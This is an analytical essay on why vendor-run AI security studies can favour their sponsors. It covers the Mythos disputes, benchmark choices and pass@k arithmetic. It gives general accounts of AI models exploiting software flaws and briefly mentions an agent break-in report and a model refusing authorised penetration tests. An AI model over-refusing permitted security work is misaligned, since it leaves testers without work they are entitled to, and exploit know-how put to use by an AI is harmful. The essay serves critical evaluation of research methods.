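# Vendor-run AI security research and the limits of its independence

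## What a vendor-run security study is and what independence means

Vendor-run AI security research is research on what AI systems can break into or protect, published by companies that sell security products, security services or AI models. Many of these studies concern vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider make a program do things its owner never intended, and exploits, which are the code or input used to break in through those flaws. Often the same company chooses the software to test, builds the system that attacks it, pays for the computing and reports the results. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, described the wider practice at a 2024 workshop by saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

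### An invented study

Harrow Security is an invented company that sells subscriptions to an AI vulnerability scanner. It runs its system on 100 open-source programs and announces 40 exploits. The numbers are also invented, but real studies go through the same stages.

Harrow's staff first choose the study's question and the software to test the scanner on. They ask whether the scanner can exploit flaws in web applications, and they pick 100 applications. They could instead have asked how often it raises false alarms, or picked software that has already survived years of attack.

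An AI language model on its own only produces text, so the engineers next build a *harness* around it, made up of prompts, tools for running code, a memory of what it has tried, rules for retrying, and filters that discard weak results. The harness is part of a longer chain of software, the *exploitation pipeline*, which points models at targets, runs attempts to find or exploit flaws, and checks which attempts succeeded. An *attempt* is one run of the pipeline on one target. Harrow pays for enough computing time to make ten attempts on each program, 1,000 in all.

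The testers then need a *success check* to decide whether an attempt worked. This might be a fixed rule (such as whether the attacker obtained a secret file the testers had planted), a second AI model that reads the log, or a person.

The last step is the report, where the vendor chooses how to present the results. "Harrow exploited 40 of 100 programs" and "Harrow succeeded in 4% of its attempts" can both be true of the same run, if Harrow made 1,000 attempts and exploited 40 programs exactly once each. The vendor will probably use the first sentence in its press release because it sounds more impressive.

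Harrow may also send its findings to each program's *maintainers*, who are responsible for the program and accept or reject reports of flaws in it. A flaw that becomes public can receive a public identifier called a *CVE*. *Output verification* means that someone outside Harrow confirms individual results, whether through this process or another.

If the testers know in advance which flaws a test set contains, they can report two more figures, *precision* and *recall*. Suppose the 100 programs contain 200 known flaws, and the scanner reports 80, of which 60 are on the list and 20 are false alarms. Its precision, the share of its reported flaws that are real, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the real flaws that it found, is 60 out of 200, or 30%. A company can truthfully quote the 75% without mentioning that the scanner missed 140 of the 200 flaws.

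### Conflict of interest

Harrow has a *conflict of interest*, even though nothing in its study so far involves a lie. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could influence a judgment, whether or not it does. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), which covers doctors, researchers and drug companies, divides the idea into three parts: a primary interest (such as the integrity of research), a secondary interest (such as money), and circumstances that create a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence decisions about the primary one.

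On this account, a conflict of interest exists before anyone makes a decision. Harrow already has one when it picks its targets, and would still have it if every later choice were impeccable. Bias is a skew in the result itself, and fraud is deliberate deception, such as reporting an exploit that nobody ran. A company with a conflict of interest can still produce an unbiased study, while a sloppy success check can badly bias the work of a researcher with no stake in the result.

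Harrow might reply that readers should judge it by its conduct or its results rather than its revenue. The committee considered both replies. It argued that outsiders can rarely determine motives, because research involves many small judgments that nobody can practically review, and revenue may influence researchers without their noticing. It also argued that most people who rely on the results are not equipped to judge them, and those who are may finish only after the harm is done. The point about results applies less to security than to medicine, because a competent stranger can often rerun a working exploit on a spare machine, and nobody can rerun a clinical trial that way. Some vendor research therefore falls outside the committee's argument, though how much depends on what the vendor claims.

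### Four different interests

"Commercial interest" lumps together stakes that pull in different directions.

A company that sells defences gains if the threat looks large. For example, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for the field, discloses that one co-author helped found Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Its disclosure statement acknowledges that the chapter on governing agents could expand the market for such tools.

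Harrow sells the discovery of security flaws, so it gains if its own tool looks best. It needs the flaws to be real and rivals to miss them. How much criminals use AI matters less to Harrow, although heavy use would be unlikely to hurt it.

A model developer benefits when its model looks both capable and safe, but these goals can conflict. A model's ability to write exploits may impress a customer but alarm a regulator. The market-research firm Forrester observed in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* that developers' reports about criminals misusing their models are partly marketing, designed to show that the developer spotted the abuse, stopped it and added guardrails.

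A company that sells evaluations benefits when its clients return. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, which tests models and audits security for AI developers and governments, and two of the three hold equity in it. Gekker and colleagues disclosed that several of their recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market. They did not discuss the incentive to keep existing clients happy, which is harder to record on a disclosure form.

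One company can hold several of these stakes at once, but identifying which apply helps a reader judge which way its findings might be biased. If a seller of defences reports that most AI-driven attacks fail, the finding runs against its interest and deserves somewhat more credit.

### Independent in what respect

A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation that neither made nor sells the system it evaluates. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves several others. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argued that evaluators should also be able to use their own judgment on methods and interpretation, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Infrastructure includes computing power, access to the models, data, tools and funding. They distinguished authority over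 an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, and looked for both in twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure had partial independence at most. The distinction is useful, though twelve projects coded from documents can illustrate this pattern but not show that it holds generally.

One way to judge a security study's independence is to ask who pays, who builds the test, who controls access to the systems, and who may publish. Harrow controls all four, as the big AI developers often do. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that these companies largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

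A study can be independent in some respects and not in others. A clear recent example is the six-week pilot at OpenAI that the non-profit research lab Transluce described in November 2026 in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. The lab takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the individual Transluce staff members, and decides whether to grant any access they request beyond the agreed terms. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and the report may not include results on internal-only models.

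OpenAI described its more usual terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It said that it offers all its outside assessors payment or free model use, which some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. It also said that it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The payment rule stops OpenAI from buying a particular finding, but it doesn't remove an assessor's hope of another contract. The approval rule lets OpenAI decide what assessors can publish about its own models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accordingly treats access rights, the handling of information, evaluator independence and legal protection as separate terms to settle before a review begins.

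A study can be independent of some companies but not others. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems for business rather than a security study, is an example. Its authors all work for Iterate.ai, which paid the entire $245.99 cost of running the models. Iterate.ai accepted no credits, discounts or early access from the companies behind the systems it ranked, and did not notify them, so the study is independent of those companies. But Iterate.ai sells business AI, and several of the eleven ranked systems belong to its competitors. The authors left Iterate.ai's own products out of the ranking and disclosed all of this, so readers can at least see the remaining commercial interest.

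### Four kinds of claim

How much any of this matters depends on what the vendor is claiming.

An *existence claim* is a claim that something happened at least once, such as "Our system exploited a real flaw in this program." If Harrow hands over the exploit and it works on an unmodified copy of the program, the flaw is real and exploitable, regardless of who paid for the discovery or how much they stood to gain. A tally of credited CVEs, such as the one the security company AISLE publishes, is a set of existence claims. Evidence that the AI found the flaw without human help has to come from records of the run, because the exploit alone doesn't show how the flaw was found.

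A *rate claim* says how often something happens, so it needs the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Harrow's 40 exploits amount to a success rate of 40% per program or 4% per attempt. If Harrow's staff tried 250 programs but reported only the 100 most promising, and had no successes among the rest, the rate per program falls to 16%. Someone who had all 40 working exploits could not tell from them how many programs Harrow tried or how many attempts it made.

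A *comparative claim* is a claim that one system does better than another under comparable conditions. To show that its scanner beats a rival's, Harrow would need to test both on the same targets, with similar budgets and the same success check, and put comparable effort into setting up each tool. Its engineers have spent months adjusting their own harness and perhaps an afternoon installing a rival's. Harrow would also need to rule out *contamination*, which occurs when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data or are used to tune a harness. The usual precaution is a *held-out set*, made up of test items that the developers of the competing systems have never had. Harrow chose the targets, so its developers have probably seen them.

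A *prevalence claim* is about how common something is in the world, such as "40% of open-source programs are open to AI attack" or "a third of break-ins now use AI". Supporting one requires a representative sample, and 100 web applications that Harrow picked for its own reasons are not representative. People can easily and innocently mistake evidence that something exists for evidence that it is common. Forrester, discussing a report by the AI developer Anthropic on attackers who used its Claude model, cited early attempts as evidence that fully autonomous attacks are getting closer. Those attempts don't establish whether such attacks make up one in ten or one in a million, and a seller of defences would benefit if readers assumed the higher figure.

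Claims about rates, comparisons and prevalence depend on choices that readers of the report cannot see. A conflict of interest matters most for these claims, because each choice can be defensible on its own and still favor the vendor's financial interests.

### The case for the vendors

Vendor-run studies are still useful, because vendors employ many of the people who know how to do the work and hold data that nobody else has. Forrester pointed out that only the companies running the models can see how attackers use them, and warned that security teams who dismiss vendor reports as hype create blind spots for themselves. OpenAI also ran an experiment on a scale that few organisations outside the major developers could match. Before releasing a model's weights, it retrained the model for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that someone could do with it. It therefore asked outsiders to criticise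 its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment, and changed the process after their comments.

Without vendors, much of this research would probably not exist. Funding matters less for some studies than for others, and *IBIB* cost less than $250 to run. But someone also has to pay the staff who design and check a study, and a company with a product to promote has a reason to do so that a university may lack. The National Academies committee, which was critical of undisclosed payments, likewise credited ties between medicine and industry with important benefits in new tests and treatments.

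Vendors can also fairly say that their critics have stakes. The committee counted professional advancement and recognition among secondary interests, and these apply to any academic who needs a striking result. Non-profits need to keep their funders. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, for example, lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, accepts no funding from AI companies but uses significant amounts of free model time. The need for access also puts pressure on outside reviewers. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, stood by their report on a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again had shaped their judgment calls in drafting and redacting it. Several people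 who want independent verification written into law, including Kalkar and colleagues, work for organisations that might expect to do the verifying.

These stakes are not necessarily equal. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that every researcher has a personal interest in their subject. A conflict arises when other people rely on someone's judgment and a secondary interest threatens to displace the one that should come first. By this standard, a scanner company that ranks scanners has a conflict, while a professor who finds software flaws fascinating only has an interest. The size of the company's stake is also much easier to look up.

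## Choosing the question, the targets and the comparison

Harrow, the invented scanner company, can report every result accurately and still produce a study that favours it, because it chose what to test and what to compare it with. The best measurements of this effect come from medicine. Companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs, and most trial reports name the funder, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out, so researchers can compare sponsored trials with the rest.

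### Sponsored drug trials

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the studies with other funders reported that a product worked, one would expect about 64% of the sponsored studies to report the same.

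Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the gap. The reviewers compared how the studies assigned patients to treatments, followed them up and reported outcomes, and found no difference in these. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checklists for bias miss whatever biases sponsored research.

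Part of the gap may be innocent. A company that knows its drug well may only pay for trials it expects to go well, and its drug would then win more often even if every trial were fair. But this doesn't easily explain cases where two companies test the same pair of drugs and each finds its own drug better, since they can't both be right about the same kind of patient.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006) showed that sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs usually favoured the sponsor's drug. Heres, Davis and colleagues collected 42 reports of head-to-head trials, most of which had company funding. They took the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and hid the doses. Two doctors who didn't know who had paid for the trials rated which drug each abstract favoured.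 The doctors agreed every time, and the sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30. Peer review made no visible difference, as the sponsor's drug won in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts. Where different companies had tested the same pair of drugs, the winner tended to change with the sponsor.

More recent figures look similar. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry alone funded and in 80% of those with mixed funding. These percentages probably overstate the general rate, because doctors tend to cite successful trials more often than failures.

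### How to beat a weak opponent

Heres and colleagues also read the full trial reports to find out how this could happen, and the clearest explanation was the dose of the rival drug. Research from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses cause more movement problems without working any better. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials, but competitors consistently used higher doses, and several trials allowed up to 12 mg. Some also set a minimum of 4 mg, so doctors could not go below that when side effects appeared. Other trials set the dose too low, capping olanzapine at 15 mg when its most effective dose was 20 mg.

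A company can also make a competing drug look worse by running a short trial. Doctors have to increase the dose of some drugs slowly, so the trial may end before those drugs have taken full effect. Including patients whom the competing drug has already failed to help can also bias the result. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of its rivals arrived, and investigators seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients. The company also chooses what to measure. If doctors already know that drug A causes little weight gain and drug B causes a lot, a trial that measures weight gain will make A look good, but doctors will learn very little from it.

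None of this requires false data. Patients on 12 mg of risperidone do have the side effects that the investigators record, and a reader who checked every number against the patient files would find no errors.

Heres and colleagues called their analysis speculative, described most of the problems as subtle, and did not accuse the companies of trying to mislead anyone. To prove that a particular dose had determined a trial's result, someone would have to repeat the trial with a better dose. They also found that sponsored trials often had better methods than independent ones, some of which were too small to be conclusive.

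They suggested that a company could ask its competitor to recommend the dose, since the manufacturer knows its own drug best. This advice also applies well to security. If Harrow asked a rival to configure the rival's scanner before the test, Harrow could no longer win because that scanner was badly set up. But Harrow would still choose the flaws, and could pick the one kind that its own scanner handles best.

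### AISLE's test of Anthropic's claims

Choices of this kind were central to a dispute between two AI companies in April 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to a limited group of organisations to help them find and fix flaws in important software. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* summarised the announcement before disputing part of it. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its examples included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and a 17-year-old flaw in another, FreeBSD, that the model had found and exploited without human help.

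In its technical post on Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose a convenient comparison, its own earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. It reported that Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. This comparison can show that Anthropic's models have improved, but not that the new one is ahead of other developers' models. Anthropic also described an internal benchmark of about a thousand open-source projects on which it regularly runs its models.

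Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws. He published his reply within two days, asking how much of Anthropic's published analysis small, cheap models could recover if given the right piece of code. Several of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

For the FreeBSD flaw, Fort cut out the faulty function and gave it to eight models. He told them that it handled login credentials arriving over the network and that the sender controlled the credential's length, then asked them to look for security problems. The function copies up to 400 bytes of the credential into a space with 96 bytes left, so an attacker can overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory and use this to take over the machine. All eight models spotted the overflow. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a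 time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (the units of text that models process).

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. It combines a missing check on a number in a network message with a comparison that gives the wrong answer when two numbers are about two billion apart. An attacker who picks the right number can crash the system. One of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the full chain of errors. Kimi K2 worked out part of it, while Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

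Fort's third test used code that looks dangerous but is safe. In a short Java program, a user's input appears to reach a database query, but the program discards it first. Fort gave it to more than 25 models and described the results as close to "inverse scaling", with small models outperforming large ones. His full results are more mixed. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three runs while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all three, and several of the cheapest models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed too. DeepSeek R1, one of the open models he highlighted for passing, has 671 billion parameters in total. The test also used only one short program, which Fort thought was almost certainly in the training data of large models, so it is weak evidence for a claim about model size.

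### A conclusion that fits the product

Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model". By the system he meant the software and expertise that direct a model to the right code, check its findings and report them to maintainers. AISLE sells such a system and can run it on models from different developers. If most of the ability were in Anthropic's model, a customer might reasonably go to Anthropic instead. AISLE later used the research in its marketing, and its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* advises defenders to judge security products by the system.

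The conclusion might still be right, but these tests are poorly suited to establishing it. Finding out whether the system or the model matters more would require testing several models in the same system and several systems with the same model. Fort's first study varied the models and used no system. On the OpenBSD flaw, his own grades for the models ranged from A+ to F on identical code, which suggests that the choice of model matters quite a lot.

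Fort also left out the most relevant model, Mythos Preview. He compared the small models with Anthropic's published description of what it had done, rather than running it on the same prompts. The UK's AI Security Institute did test Mythos Preview, but most outsiders could not get access.

A reader named Chase Brower then tested the FreeBSD result by giving one of the small models the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test, ran it on more models, and added the results to his post on 9 April. Six models each had three runs on each version. They caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. Three of the six called both versions vulnerable in every run.

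This considerably weakens "eight out of eight". A model that always answers "vulnerable" would also score perfectly on a test with only faulty code. The models did somewhat better than that, because they named the right overflow and mostly got the arithmetic right. But the original test had no safe version of the function, so it could not show whether they could tell safe code from vulnerable code.

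Fort took the false alarms as further evidence that a model needs a good system around it. This is reasonable, but it means either outcome would have suited AISLE. Small models' successes suggested that Anthropic's model was nothing special, and their failures suggested that customers needed a system to catch the mistakes.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The most common objection to Fort's study is that he gave the models the flawed function and a hint about where the dangerous data comes from. Recognising a flaw under those conditions is much easier than finding the function among the about 35,000 files in FreeBSD's kernel.

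Fort said much of this himself. In his post, he described the results as an "upper bound" on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and acknowledged that some prompts contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. He also said that he did not let the models run code or use tools, and that Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable. He argued that a short piece of code is a realistic input because a well-designed system narrows the search before the model looks closely. But the caveats come near the end of a long post, and the summary at the top says that small models "recovered much of the same analysis".

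Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested the objection directly in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times per file. Only 3 of these 80 runs named the right function as the main finding. The models did much better when given the function alone. On the FreeBSD flaw, for example, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each identified the nature of the bug in all eight runs.

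These results support the objection, with reservations. Semgrep used a deliberately simple prompt, whereas Anthropic let Mythos Preview form a theory about the code and then run tests. Semgrep also did not test Mythos Preview, so its study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the method. Semgrep concluded that models work better when conventional software first picks out suspicious code. Its own tools are software of this kind, and it described the finding as "not unwelcome".

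Fort responded by building nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that examines whole files. *System Over Model* describes how it prompts a cheap model to summarise each file, look for flaws, and then review its own findings sceptically. Fort ran it with six models on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. It caught the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file.

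The second test is better evidence for his thesis than the first. Three models were in both tests, and their false alarms on repaired code fell from 4 in 9 runs to 1 in 9, even though they had to read a whole file in the second. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the second counted only false alarms about this particular flaw, and the scanner might have raised others.

Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel. It produced hundreds of findings that passed its own checks, many of them wrong. He ranked them by confidence and used coding assistants to examine the top 30 to 40 more closely. Several were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix. The computing for this and his other experiments that weekend cost less than $100. So cheap models can find new bugs in a large codebase if someone sorts through the results. But Fort might not have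 noticed Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw this way, because it would have had to rank near the top of those hundreds of findings.

He was also selective about which known flaws to use as tests. The follow-up includes no new attempt to find the OpenBSD flaw, which most of the models had failed on the first time. He tried the scanner on flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reliably found only a handful, and he used the one it found most reliably for the published comparison. He disclosed this and added that there were others that none of the models could find. But anyone who saw only the results table would get too favourable an impression.

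The choice of targets can change a study's conclusion. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests of two public models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five of Anthropic's findings. Both models reproduced the findings in FreeBSD and in the encryption library Botan. Only Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, and neither model fully reproduced the findings in the video software FFmpeg or the encryption library wolfSSL. A company could truthfully report only the FreeBSD and Botan results to argue that public models match Mythos Preview, or only the FFmpeg and wolfSSL results to argue that they don't.

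### The question each company asked

Much of the disagreement between AISLE and Anthropic comes from asking different questions. Anthropic's Firefox comparison tested whether models could build working exploits. Fort mostly tested whether models could recognise flaws, though he also asked them how they would exploit the FreeBSD one. The full attack needed over 1,000 bytes of instructions, but there was room for only 304. Mythos Preview had solved this by splitting the attack across 15 network requests. None of the small models proposed this. Several suggested other solutions, but Fort did not check whether they worked.

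Fort accepted that Mythos Preview's real strength might be building exploits, but he argued that finding and fixing flaws matters more to defenders, who rarely need a complete exploit. This is a fair argument about what defenders should buy, but it does little to rebut Anthropic's claim about attacks. Semgrep's *Mythos* also identifies exploits, rather than detection, as the model's biggest advance.

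Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* makes a questionable comparison. It tests how well AI systems find one type of flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos placed 15th out of 17 for recall. But Semgrep ran it inside an Anthropic security product that looks for many types of flaw at once. Semgrep also used an AI model to judge Mythos's answers and a fixed matching rule for the other systems. It disclosed both differences, but they make the ranking hard to interpret, and testing a general-purpose product on one narrow task can put it at a disadvantage.

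Fort later made a broader comparison while replying to critics on a discussion forum. He cited a tracker run by the University of California, Berkeley, on which AISLE outranked Anthropic in four of eight categories, including the total number of credited flaws. He took this as clear evidence that Mythos is not significantly better than other models at finding unknown flaws. However, AISLE did not lead in the other four categories, and it had been running its system on real software since mid-2025, months before Mythos existed as a product. The totals also depend on which programs each company examined and how many people it assigned to the work.

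Anthropic concluded that its new model was a major advance, AISLE concluded that the system mattered more than the model, and Semgrep concluded that conventional scanning should come first. Each company favoured what it sells. This resembles the antipsychotic trials, but three companies in one public argument are not a systematic sample. Their conclusions also don't contradict each other as directly, because a better model, a good system and a conventional scanner could all help.

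### The case for specialised models

In May a fourth company made the case for another product. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* that security needs "vertical foundation models", meaning AI models trained for security work. All five authors gave e-mail addresses at SuperIntel, which makes two such models, one that judges whether code is vulnerable and one that plans attacks for authorised security testing. The authors compared these with six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their limitations section doesn't mention that they had built two of the eight models.

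The first test used 150 functions from a public benchmark by other researchers, so SuperIntel did not choose the individual items. Its defence model raised false alarms on 9.7% of the safe functions, compared with 15% to 46% for the six general-purpose models. The closest competitor, OpenAI's Codex 5.3, raised 11 false alarms to SuperIntel's 7, a small difference on 72 safe functions. Four of the general-purpose models found more of the real flaws than SuperIntel's did. The paper emphasises false alarms because each one takes up a security team's time. That priority is sensible for some customers, but a customer who worries more about missed flaws might prefer a different model.

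GPT-5.4 ran without its reasoning mode and came last in overall accuracy. The other general-purpose models had some form of reasoning switched on. GPT-5.4 might have come last anyway, but this test doesn't show how accurate it would have been with reasoning on.

SuperIntel had much more control over the second test. Its authors built five web applications, planted 118 flaws in them, and compared four ways of searching for those flaws. They used Anthropic's Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool, for the main results. Adding up the results for the five applications gives these totals:

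| Method | Flaws found, out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with a simple prompt | 17 (14%) |
| Claude Code with added security tools | 36 (31%) |
| Claude Code with those tools and SuperIntel's testing procedures | 83 (70%) |
| Claude Code in SuperIntel's more automated pipeline, without the added tools | 68 (58%) |

These totals don't match the paper's abstract, which says that general-purpose models found only 4% to 8% of the flaws on their own and 10% to 19% with added tools. The paper cites the same results for those lower figures. It also describes SuperIntel's procedures as a fourfold improvement over general-purpose models with the same tools, but 83 is only about 2.3 times 36. Whatever the explanation, the discrepancies make the general-purpose models look weaker and SuperIntel's procedures look stronger.

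The results also give only weak support to the argument for specialised models. The best score came from a general-purpose model that followed SuperIntel's testing procedures. The authors reported that SuperIntel's own models found a similar number of flaws when they replaced Claude in the automated pipeline. This is decent evidence that a good procedure helps, but it gives customers little reason to buy a specialised model. One reason to buy one is that GPT-5.4 repeatedly refused to carry out the security tests, while SuperIntel's attack model did not. Refusals are a problem for professional testers, though they don't show that the model lacks the ability.

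According to the paper, the five applications "serve as both evaluation targets and training environments" for SuperIntel's models. This contamination makes any score for those models on these applications hard to trust. It matters less for the totals in the table, because Claude produced those. However, the same team planted the flaws and wrote the procedures for finding them, so the procedures may suit these applications unusually well. Applications built by someone else would be a better test.

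The researchers did try to include stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos, which was still in private preview, but their requests were repeatedly refused as a potential cybersecurity risk. The makers of the leading models can therefore limit which comparisons other companies can run, and a vendor may end up beating older models because it could not test newer ones.

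## How compute, attempts and the software around the model shape the score

Even if a test uses fair targets and fair competitors, the company still decides how many attempts its system gets, how long each attempt lasts and what software supports it. Spending more on any of these can raise the score without any change to the model.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a system has a chance p of exploiting a program in one attempt, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

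1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds in 2% of attempts has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, because 0.98^50 is about 0.36.

Harrow, the invented scanner company, succeeded in 4% of its attempts. If every program had the same 4% chance, Harrow would exploit about 4 of the 100 programs with one attempt on each, about 34 with ten, and about 87 with 50. (Harrow's own total after ten attempts on each was 40, because no program was exploited twice.) Harrow could truthfully report any of these numbers for the same scanner, depending on how much it spent.

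Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts *pass@k*. Nobody knows p in practice, so they estimate pass@k from a record of n attempts with c successes. Imagine drawing k of the recorded attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(n−c, k) of those draws contain nothing but failures. The share of draws with at least one success is

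1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

With one success in ten attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 126/252, or 50%, because half of all possible draws of five include the successful one. Putting the observed 10% into the first formula gives 41%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The estimator only works when k is no larger than n, so estimating the result for 50 attempts from three recorded ones requires assuming independence and extrapolating.

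That assumption often fails. An average success rate of 2% could mean that each attempt has a 2% chance of exploiting any given program, or that the model always exploits two programs in 100 and never exploits the other 98. In the second case, the model exploits the same number of programs with 50 attempts at each as with one.

Real results usually lie between these extremes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total. If every problem had had the same one-in-eight chance of being solved in each run, the expected total would have been about 11. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 127 runs of many different models together solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. It estimates that with further repeats the share solved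 would probably level off below 70%. That ceiling applied to the models of that period, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

Because the formula assumes that attempts are independent, it can also underestimate what a long campaign can achieve. A system that remembers what it learned from earlier attempts may be more likely to succeed on later ones.

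### What a run of failures can rule out

The same arithmetic applies when every attempt fails. With a true success rate of p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest true rate that a tester can't rule out at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. So 50 failed attempts still allow a true rate of about 6%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

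A company that sells defences therefore has the opposite temptation to Harrow's. Suppose it sends an AI attacker against its own firewall ten times and reports no break-ins. The approximation is rough for so few attempts, but the exact calculation still allows a success rate as high as 26%. The company has reported its test accurately, but the small budget makes the firewall look safer than the test has shown it to be.

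### The software around the model

In August 2026 the security company TrendAI announced a score of 97% on CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The system receives a flawed program and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. On the same leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

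TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* credits the result to the system around the model. TrendAI used seven models from four developers, and its main one, Claude Opus 4.6, is older than either of the models TrendAI beat. About 30% of its roughly 1,460 successes used no AI model. Many of those came from fuzzing, a decades-old technique that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until one crashes it.

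TrendAI's 97% is the score of a whole system, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% without TrendAI's fuzzing, memory or other models. The comparison can be fair for a customer, who gets the whole system, but it can't show how much of the 12-point gap came from any particular part. Subtracting the 440 or so successes that used no model leaves about 68% of the benchmark, but that isn't the models' score either, since they might well have solved the tasks that fuzzing solved first.

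TrendAI makes a stronger claim, that a better model is worth "a few percentage points" and a better system is worth 50 points. Like AISLE's similar argument, this claim favours what the company sells, and supporting it would need tests that vary the model and the system separately. TrendAI's result is still decent evidence that good engineering can make up for an older model. Other companies' systems are a more natural comparison, and TrendAI's lead over them was smaller, with Sangfor scoring 93.2% and Microsoft 91.0%.

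TrendAI doesn't make clear how many attempts its 97% score reflects. It went through 60 rounds of development, and the score could count tasks solved in one final pass or in any of those rounds. A score from one final pass would be much better evidence of how the system might do on software it had never seen. The system also has a memory that passes lessons from each solved task to later ones in the same project or with the same kind of flaw. This memory covers more than 180 projects, nearly as many as the benchmark contains.

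TrendAI put the total cost at about $6,000 in model fees. It also said that an AI attempt on a task that fuzzing could have solved costs $6. At that price, the roughly 1,020 successes that needed a model would cost about $6,100, not counting failed attempts. Most of those successes may have cost much less, or the $6,000 may leave out some of the work. The total does leave out staff costs and the more than 20 years of vulnerability research that TrendAI says went into the memory.

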